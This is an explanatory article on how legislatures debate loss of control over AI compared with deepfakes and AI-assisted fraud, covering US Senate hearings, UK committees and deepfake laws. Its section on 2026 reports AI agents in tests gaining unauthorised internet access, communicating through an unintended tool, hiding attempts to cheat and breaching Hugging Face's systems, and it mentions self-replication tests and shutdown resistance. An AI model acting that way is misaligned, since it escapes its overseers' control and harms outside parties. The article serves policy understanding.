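# How parliaments debate loss of control over advanced AI, compared with deepfakes and fraud

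## Two kinds of AI risk and the ways a legislature can take them up

Since 2023, legislators in several countries have discussed two kinds of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The first already has victims, such as people whose faces appear in faked sexual images or who lose money to phone scams that use cloned voices. The second, which has not happened and may never happen, is that people lose the ability to direct or stop the AI systems they have built, possibly leading to mass death. Most of the AI laws that legislatures have passed concern the first kind.

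Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of members of Parliament (MPs) on 30 November 2026 that AI was in danger of developing beyond human control, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But the AI offences already in British law cover other acts, such as making or sharing a faked sexual image of a real person.

### The basic terms

A *deepfake* is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice that passes for a real person. A pupil makes one, for example, by using an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude picture. *AI-assisted fraud* is ordinary fraud carried out with AI, as when a criminal clones a daughter's voice from a short video, rings her father and asks for money. Both are *near-term harms*, or current harms, which are harms from AI that already have victims. Dangerous advice from a chatbot is another. More than 100 independent experts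 wrote the International AI Safety Report at the British government's request. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report treats the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as well documented.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since ceased to be one. MPs use "frontier AI race" to mean a global competition to build and control the most advanced systems, as the chair of one hearing explained in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

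An *AI agent* uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement, whereas a chatbot answers a request and stops. For example, an agent told to fix a fault in a program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again. According to the Safety Report, this independence makes it harder for a person to step in before a mistake does damage, a point that Inside Privacy highlights in *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

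If agents can write software, they can also help to write AI. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement, for example when a model designs, trains and tests its own successor, which then does the same. IFP, a policy institute, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is much less well understood how much that would speed up AI development or what dangers it would bring.

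One feared result is *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, such as a single system better than the best people at chemistry, law, programming and persuasion. Each bill on the subject has its own definition. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat with a bill to outlaw superintelligence, describes his target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". The Common Dreams article that quotes him, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, refers instead to systems that can exceed human capabilities. These tests differ because a system might outdo people at most things and still obey them, while a system with narrower skills might not obey them.

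*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. One example would be an agent that copied itself onto servers its operator could not reach and kept working there. Published definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that it be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less strict. It covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025).

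Two legislators can both say "loss of control" and mean events of very different size. On the widest definition, a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is already a loss-of-control event, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out. An AI policy practitioner interviewed there calls the concept "poorly defined to date". On a narrow definition, AI systems could not yet cause such an event; Computer Weekly reports that this was the Safety Report's judgement in early 2026. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries for a common definition that policymakers could act on, and did not find one.

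*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting disempowerment of humanity or extinction. Loss of control could cause such harm. So could a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen, though the AI would then be doing what its user wanted.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Legislators face the question now largely because of what agents did in 2026. According to El Demócrata's *Controles actuales no bastan para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026), about 1,200 agents in tests at OpenAI between May and July exchanged 70,000 messages and files through a tool not designed for the purpose, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hid attempts to cheat. Agents under evaluation also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly,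 concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system outside the laboratory, but it did not conclude that humans had lost control.

By May, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier AI, had found that advanced systems were rapidly getting better at complex cyberattacks, according to the British technology department (DSIT) in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself elsewhere, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could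 outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that in November 2026 AISI told the prime minister that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

### What separates the two kinds of risk for a legislator

A woman shown in a faked sexual image can go to the police, write to her representative, give evidence to a committee and say what remedy she wants. Loss of control has no such victim, and the people who speak about it are researchers, company executives and campaigners, who describe what might happen to everybody.

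There is also little doubt that near-term harms occur. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts deepfake fraud among the things that already harm people daily, and the summary in the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* describes increasing evidence of real-world harm. The extent of the harm is less clear. According to Computer Weekly, the Safety Report found malicious use hard to assess because systematic data is lacking.

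For catastrophic harm, legislators have to rely mostly on expert judgement. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks anonymously over three rounds. The experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further AI-specific measures. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%.

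Those numbers are alarming, but they depend on how the study defined "catastrophic". The term could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. A wave of fraud that cost $101 billion would therefore qualify, even if it had no effect on human control of AI. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief and warn that small changes to the scale could push a risk across the 10% line. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The two results concern different outcomes, so a legislator who quotes either one without its threshold gives the chamber very little information.

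AISI said it believed that capabilities could outrun oversight but remained "highly uncertain", in a letter that Burnham read to MPs and that LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes. The UN panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

When an uncertain harm is easy to repair, a legislature can wait for the first case before it acts. Legislatures treat fraud roughly this way, since a bank can refund a victim and Parliament can tighten the rules the following year. Faked images are harder to repair, because copies can keep circulating after a website deletes a picture, and deletion does not undo the distress. The 2026 Safety Report defines loss of control as very costly or impossible to reverse. That gives anyone who accepts the definition a reason to legislate before there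 is a case to learn from, though people who doubt that loss of control can happen will see the same law as a burden with no demonstrated benefit.

The legal tools differ as well. Fraud is a crime in Britain whatever tools the fraudster uses, and a legislature can extend an offence about intimate photographs to cover pictures that only appear to show the victim. There is no obvious offence to extend to loss of control, because there may be no offender. An AI agent cannot stand trial, and its developer may not have intended to lose control of it. Laws on loss of control therefore tend to place duties on companies in advance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* explains that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU code calls for companies to assess and mitigate the risk.

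A country can do a good deal about deepfakes by prosecuting people on its own territory who make and share them, although foreign websites remain a nuisance. It can do much less about a model that a foreign company trains abroad. The UN panel warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* accordingly asks for an international agreement on human control. President Donald Trump, whose country produces much of the world's frontier AI, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

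### Cases that fall in between

AI-enabled cyberattacks fall between the two kinds of risk. They have identifiable victims, they happen now, and unauthorised access to a computer has been a crime in Britain since 1990. But they could also become much larger, for instance by hitting a power grid or a hospital network. In November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, to take services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, but this was an inference made while investigators were still at work. LBC reported no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

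Saeri and colleagues classify such cases by whether the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon. If it does, they put it under weapons and cyberattacks. If misalignment or an accident could also cause the same harm, they put it under dangerous capabilities, though they acknowledge that the two categories overlap. The Hugging Face breach, for example, is hard to classify because it looked like a crime to the victim but came from AI agents that were being tested. An offence that depends on what a person knew and intended covers an ordinary hacker but may well miss an event like this one.

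False information is another mixed case. It can be a single deepfake that harms one politician, but the experts in the same survey placed it among the five most severe AI risks of the next five years. Bad medical advice from a chatbot has a known victim, but as with loss of control, no one intended the harm.

### The forums and what each can compel

A member who wants to raise any of this can choose from several procedures, but few of them can change the law. The table describes the British procedures.

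| Procedure | What happens | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | Members question witnesses in public | Committees can summon most private witnesses and demand papers; ministers attend by convention |
| Oral question | A minister answers in the chamber and members follow up for a few minutes | A reply, however thin |
| Short debate without a vote | Members speak, usually for 30 to 90 minutes, and a minister responds | A statement of the government's position |
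| Backbench debate | Members outside the government choose the subject; some debates end in a vote on a motion | A ministerial response; a motion expresses the House's opinion and rarely binds the government |
| Select committee report | A committee publishes findings and recommendations after an inquiry | A written government answer, normally within two months, but no compliance |
| Private member's bill | A legislator who is not a minister proposes a law | Full legal force if it passes, which is rare without government support |
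| Amendment | A member or minister proposes a change to a bill already in progress | Full legal force if both Houses accept it and the bill passes |
| Government bill | A minister proposes a law, with government time and usually a majority behind it | Full legal force once it passes and receives royal assent |

Legislators can press hardest on detail in hearings. The Liaison Committee, where Burnham appeared, consists of the chairs of the specialist select committees and questions the prime minister at intervals. Its members asked Burnham's predecessor, Sir Keir Starmer, 107 questions in one sitting, according to the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Work of the Prime Minister* (2026). An oral question yields much less. When Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town raised the global governance of AI in the House of Lords in June 2026, the minister's opening reply, reproduced in Westminster Brief's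 *Artificial Intelligence*, contained no new commitment. The minister said that Britain was working with partners through summits, the G7 and the United Nations.

Bills also differ in how likely they are to become law. The Commons normally gives private members' bills 13 Fridays in a session, and opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. Alex Sobel, an MP, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Without government support, the proposal has little prospect of becoming law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is far more likely to pass because it is a government bill. It would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But even a government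 bill can contain weak commitments, and the government's planned amendment to this one would commit it only to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services.

The United States Congress has no equivalent of the oral question to a minister, because the president's cabinet does not sit in it. Its committees can issue subpoenas, however, and a witness who defies one risks prosecution for contempt. Only members can introduce bills. They introduce thousands in each two-year Congress and most go no further, so a bill's introduction is weak evidence that anything will follow.

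A debate shows that members are paying attention to a subject, but not what the legislature has decided. The members who attend are largely those who already care about the subject, and without a vote nobody learns what the majority thinks. Parliament can also act with little debate, for example by creating an offence through one clause of a long criminal justice bill after a few minutes' discussion, while an afternoon of speeches on another subject can leave the law unchanged.

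## 2023 and 2024: the extinction warning reaches Congress and Westminster

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence warning it had drafted, which called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed. No leader of Meta did. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 names on the first day.

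Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter seeking a pause in AI development, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) recalled. The letter called for at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The May statement made no such demand and gave no probability, date or account of how extinction might come about. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it was kept brief to "open up discussion" of dangers that people found difficult to voice. Experts who disagreed about a pause could all sign it, and a legislator could cite them in support of a licensing law, a research budget or a treaty.

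Legislators had heard this idea before the statement. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the House of Commons science committee in January 2023 that superhuman AI could kill everyone. A US Senate subcommittee held hearings two weeks before the statement and eight weeks after it, and its chair spoke about extinction very differently at each.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, opened the hearing by playing a recording of an introduction in what sounded like his own voice. He then said that software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice and that ChatGPT had written the words. He asked the room to imagine the same voice endorsing Ukraine's surrender. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), which contains the transcript, also records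 him listing harms that people had "seen already", including impersonation fraud, voice cloning, deepfakes and the harassment of women. He called the loss of jobs his own biggest nightmare.

Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman had written years earlier, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, talked about training workers.

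Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, interrupted this line of questioning. He said he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not name any. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who asked whether language models could manipulate voters.

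Altman was only partly to blame for this. Blumenthal had offered him the milder reading of his own words, and senators had more law to draw on for jobs and elections. The subject returned later in the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI, on purpose or by accident, to kill everybody, and to say what rules they would write. Altman's proposals included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, which is one route to loss of control. This answer was far more concrete than his earlier one. Senator Josh Hawley's public account that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), leads with election integrity and company liability and leaves such matters out of its headline.

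### The hearing of 25 July 2023

By late July Blumenthal was speaking of extinction in his own opening remarks. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control machine copying itself held their attention. At this second hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those fears and that many other experts had also mentioned an existential threat. He wanted a new agency that would also fund research into countermeasures, such as ones against an AI system that resisted being switched off.

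The statement probably made it easier for a senator to say this, but it does not fully explain the change. Blumenthal was also hearing from different witnesses. All three had signed the statement, and one of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade working on how to keep control over machines more capable than people.

Russell told the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would take control once they surpassed human ability, and that the field had ignored him. He said developers do not know what objectives large language models pursue, because the models learn by imitating people and probably absorb human goals. Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had recently brought forward their estimates of when AI would match human intelligence, from decades or centuries to "a few years or decades". Ten weeks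 earlier, in May, Marcus had suggested perhaps 50 years. Both forecasts were made when GPT-4 was the leading model.

Amodei divided the risks by date, with bias and misinformation already present and the threat from fully autonomous systems further off. He spent his time on a risk he placed between them, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, which could lead to catastrophe without any loss of control over AI. He said Anthropic and outside specialists had studied the question for six months and found that the tools of 2023 could supply some of the missing steps in making a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that systems two or three years later would supply the rest.

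The six witnesses at the two hearings made the following requests.

| Witness | Hearing | What the witness asked Congress to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 16 May | Create an agency to license and test models above a threshold of capability, with power to withdraw a licence; take the lead on international standards |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | 16 May | Regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself; define high-risk uses; require disclosure and impact assessments; build on existing regulators |
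| Gary Marcus, New York University | 16 May | Create a cabinet-level agency; let independent scientists examine systems before release, as in a clinical trial; work towards an international agency |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25 July | Secure the supply of chips and the models themselves; make new models pass safety tests before release; fund research on how to test them |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | 25 July | License developers and allow independent audits; greatly increase safety research; develop defences against rogue AI in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight |
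| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | 25 July | Tell people when they are dealing with a machine; ban algorithms that can decide to kill; require a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves; recall systems that break the rules |

Five of the six wanted some check on powerful models before release. The table lists only Russell's additions, but he also supported licensing and a national agency. Montgomery, the exception, opposed a new agency when Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina pressed her, and said only that some tools might need a licence.

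Russell's kill switch came closest to a rule about loss of control, and its trigger was specific enough to put into a statute. Three years later, AI agents under test did break into another company's computers. But a kill switch helps only if the system cannot stop people from using it, which would be in doubt if people were losing control. Russell's longer-term answer was to build AI that developers could prove was safe, which he admitted did not yet exist.

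Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. "Nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress," he said. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, then asked about scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. She said small banks had told her they were worried. Amodei replied that such calls were already illegal and that he favoured stronger protections. Klobuchar also asked about a federal right to control the use of one's own name, image and voice, because only about half of the states gave people such a right. Bengio said the penalties for counterfeiting people should be at least as heavy as those for counterfeiting money.

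These exchanges took a few minutes and brought out a gap in the law, a possible remedy and a view on sentencing. Legislators had nothing comparable to discuss about an AI system that nobody could switch off. Even Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concentrates on the role of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moved abroad, though the hearing's chair had opened by raising the risk of extinction.

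Some campaigners raised both present harms and catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March letter, welcomed the July hearing. Writing for the institute in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, Aguirre (2023) cited discrimination, disinformation and catastrophic risk as reasons to regulate. Critics were already arguing that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present victims.

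### Who testified, and how much influence industry had

The July hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The subcommittee continued its own series on 12 September, when it heard from William Dally of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). In 2024 it held three more hearings, on journalism, election deepfakes and what former insiders knew about AI companies. At the last, in September, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that many people inside the leading companies thought human-level AI might be only years away and could, at worst, cause human extinction.

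Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies all six hearings, which had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded passages of one to six lines for assumptions that recurred across the hearings. She focused mainly on assumptions that industry witnesses put forward and senators accepted.

Leach found three beliefs among participants. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits, often ones that did not yet exist, such as a cure for cancer. The second was that its development was inevitable. Blumenthal, for example, told the July hearing that he did not expect a pause because a "gold rush" was under way. The third was that American AI carried American values, which Congress should protect by regulating lightly and staying ahead of China. Leach argues that these beliefs drew attention away from present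 harms, including scams against older people and damage to the environment, and that the promise of future benefits did this more than the fear of extinction.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and in one place gives the proportion as ten out of sixteen. Her own table supports a weaker claim. Of the 21 people it lists, she labels eight as technology industry only. Three more, Marcus, Bengio and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, have a mixed label that includes industry, which brings the total to eleven, just over half. Including Toner and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, who had both left the industry, makes it thirteen, or 62%.

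| How industry witnesses are counted | Number out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | 38% |
| Also those with a mixed label | 11 | 52% |
| Also those formerly in the industry | 13 | 62% |

The higher totals include some of the industry's sharpest critics. Marcus told senators that the companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. Even the eight had different interests. Three ran small companies working on synthetic voices or deepfake detection, and a strict deepfake law might well have brought them customers.

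More telling, the table contains no trade union, no organisation for older people and no one who appeared as the victim of a deepfake or a scam, though it does include one government official, New Hampshire's secretary of state, and several people from the news business. The experiences of people already harmed reached these hearings mostly as anecdotes told by senators and experts. Still, the subcommittee did not ignore near-term harms, since it devoted a whole hearing in the series to election deepfakes.

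It is harder to show that senators got their assumptions from the industry. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois on AI's "enormous" potential as an example of a senator sharing the industry's view, but Durbin said this in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. He may have picked up the idea from industry elsewhere, but not from that day's testimony. Thematic analysis of this kind can show that two groups talk alike, but not who influenced whom.

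The transcripts also fit badly with Leach's conclusion that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow development or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal proposed licences for high-risk development, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke them. Altman may not have fully meant this, and licences might suit a company already in the lead. But OpenAI and IBM disagreed publicly about whether there should be an agency at all, so it is hard to argue that Congress absorbed a single industry position.

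### Westminster in 2023

The House of Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the day before Bengio and Russell testified in Washington. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who belongs to no party, had proposed that the House take note of the technology's development, its risks and ways to regulate it. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, answered for the government. It had published a White Paper in March on encouraging innovation, and had since promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models and announced an international summit on AI safety.

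In August 2023, an interim report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out twelve challenges for AI governance, starting with bias and privacy. The third, "misrepresentation", covered fake material about a real person's behaviour, opinions or character, including deepfakes. Others concerned copyright, employment, liability and the difficulty of seeing how AI models work. The twelfth was the "existential" challenge. The committee reported that some people regarded AI as a major threat to human life, and said that if this was possible, governance should protect national security. It did not say how likely it thought the threat was. The committee also asked for a narrowly drawn AI bill in the next King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, but the government did not include one in November.

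The Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined the question of likelihood in more depth, in an inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Most of the witnesses on 17 October talked about who should regulate AI, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association, supported the government's plan to leave the job to Britain's more than 95 existing regulators, though she said that some had not even thought about AI. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute also welcomed the plan, and mentioned fraud as one way people could misuse a model that worked as intended.

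Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, identified a weakness in the White Paper that matters a good deal for loss of control. It mainly covered the use of AI, he said, while many of the risks came from developers' earlier decisions. Very few British regulators had the power to examine developers. A financial regulator could act against a bank that used a chatbot carelessly, but would have no say in whether or how a company trained the model.

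By the inquiry's final session on 28 November, the government had held its summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, asked Camrose to admit that ministers had moved towards "safety first" since the White Paper. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he acknowledged a shift in emphasis but regretted that people often spoke of innovation and safety as alternatives. The institute would test frontier models, carry out or fund safety research, and exchange information with other countries. It had about £65 million a year, or £400 million in all by the end of the decade.

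A separate team in the technology department, the central AI risk function, looked at every kind of AI risk, including those from existing technology. When Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked for its budget, the official responsible for AI regulation did not know the figure and offered to provide it in writing. This suggests that ministers had prepared to talk about the other body rather than this team. It does not prove that the government was neglecting current harms, since the police and other regulators dealt with many of them from their own budgets.

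### The Lords committee's verdict of February 2024

The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. It judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It treated catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage, as a separate, lesser risk that was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. The committee saw a more immediate danger in AI making existing crimes easier, including cyberattacks, terrorism and the production of child sexual abuse material. Peers thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety risks and should correct its course.

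The first of those periods ends in February 2027 and the second in 2034. The committee also said there were no agreed warning signs of a sudden, uncontrollable jump in capability. Without them, it had less reason to be so confident in its timetable.

The committee heard from 41 witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written submissions. The evidence came from companies, academics, regulators and government officials and covered a wide range of views, but it was largely opinion. Sam Cannicott, an official in the technology department, had told the committee in November that companies were then doing almost all the evaluation of frontier models. The AI Safety Institute was about a month old at the time and had published no test results. Peers were judging the models of 2023, most of which answered questions and did little on their own, and had to guess what would come next.

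### What governments had done by the end of 2024

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed a binding national law on loss of control by the end of 2024, although the European Union had adopted its AI Act. In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, on matters such as security testing and marking AI-made content. In a speech at the hearing the following week, Blumenthal praised the commitments but also called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

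In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Its definition of the models of concern included those able to evade human control through deception. The order did not forbid companies to release a dangerous model. Because it was not a statute, the next president could cancel it without Congress, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

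Blumenthal and Hawley followed their hearings with legislative proposals. One of their bills would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so that people could sue over harm from AI-generated material. In September 2023 they also published a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced models, much as Altman, Bengio and Marcus had suggested. Congress enacted neither. Meanwhile, the Senate's leaders held a series of private forums, including one on "doomsday scenarios". They concluded in May 2024 with a policy roadmap, in which they asked committees to consider legislation and recommended large sums for AI research.

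Governments found it easier to set up institutions for testing. The United States created its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine new models before release. In both the United States and Britain, the testers depended on the companies' consent. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

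In Britain the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond took a private member's bill to create an AI authority through the Lords, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election of July 2024. Labour won that election on a manifesto that promised, in a single sentence, binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The first King's Speech after the election said only that the government would "seek to establish" suitable legislation on powerful models. No such bill had appeared by the end of the year.

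## 2024 to 2026: laws against deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud

Between August 2024 and June 2026, the legislatures of Australia, South Korea, the United States, Britain and Canada passed criminal laws on sexual deepfakes. In that time the American, British and Canadian legislatures passed no comparable law on loss of control over AI. Impersonating someone to get money was already a crime, so legislators responded to AI-assisted fraud mostly by changing the duties of banks, phone companies and websites rather than the offence itself.

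### The cases that prompted the deepfake laws

In October 2023 classmates of two American high school students took photos from the girls' social media profiles and ran them through "nudify" apps. The families asked for a federal law at a hearing in June 2024, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* by the law professor Jess Miers (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas sponsored the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, who had raised cloned-voice scams at the July 2023 hearing. Cruz said that Snapchat had removed one girl's images only after his office intervened.

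South Korea legislated faster. In August 2024 it emerged that members of Telegram chat groups, many of them teenagers, were swapping faked sexual images of classmates, teachers and relatives, often sorted by school. The National Assembly changed the law about a month later, on 26 September.

The case with the widest effect involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Hanna Ziady of CNN reported that Grok produced sexualised images of women and children for weeks around the start of 2026. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, later put the number of images at over 3 million. In Britain, the scandal led to new powers over chatbots and meant that an offence Parliament had already passed took effect sooner. In Canada, it led to a change in the wording of a bill.

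### What the deepfake laws forbid

Laws against faked images differ in whom they punish: those who build the tool, those who use it to make an image, or those who post the result.

The American law covers only the last. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery", an intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the victim did not consent, that the publisher intended or caused harm to the victim, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. Agreeing to the making of a picture does not count as consent to its publication. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime.

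The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote in February 2025, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May. Its supporters included Meta and Snap, which would have to comply with it. But company support cannot fully explain the majority, since Altman asked Congress to license his own industry in 2023 and Congress did not.

South Korea's amended sexual crimes law punishes people who view sexual deepfakes as well as those who make them. Possessing, buying, storing or viewing one can bring up to three years in prison. The maximum sentence for making or distributing one rose from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute it.

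Britain has gone furthest in criminalising the steps that come before an intimate image is shared, through three Acts that apply mainly in England and Wales. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, and expressly included deepfakes, as the law firm Kingsley Napley notes in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). It did not cover someone who made such an image and kept it. In 2024 Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to make creating these images an offence. A version of that offence became law in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which began as a government bill on another subject.

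The 2025 Act makes it an offence to intentionally create, or ask for, a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent. A request is enough for a conviction even if no image results or the person or website receiving it is abroad. The defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, a defence that ministers must review within two years. The Act received royal assent in the summer of 2025, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) that critics had accused the government of delay and that the Grok controversy prompted it to act.

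The third British law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, criminalises making, adapting or supplying a program or service for generating purported intimate images. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the developer made or supplied it for that use. Developers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to generate such images of anyone without consent. Directors who consented to the offence are liable along with the company.

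Canada's Criminal Code already banned distributing real intimate images without consent, but not faked ones. A post on the Canadian legal blog privacylawyer.ca (2026) gives the example of AI-made sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. The AI had learned from many images what she looked like, rather than altering an existing photograph, so there was no original recording for the old definition to cover. The government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025 to close the gap.

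The bill's first draft covered nudity, exposed sexual organs and explicit sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures would not have been covered, and in May 2026 a House of Commons committee added "nearly nude" images, according to Tech Newsday's *House committee expands deepfake bill to include “nearly nude” images* (2026). The bill became law on 18 June. It also covers threats to distribute such images and doubles the maximum sentence from five years to ten, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026).

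| Law | Unlawful act | Longest prison term | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing, or threatening to share | 6 months for sharing; 2 years for threats or sharing to cause distress | January 2024 |
| Australia, deepfake amendments of 2024 | Sharing; a heavier offence if the sharer also made the image | 6 years; 7 years | September 2024 |
| South Korea, amendments of 2024 | Making or distributing; possessing or viewing | 7 years; 3 years | October 2024 |
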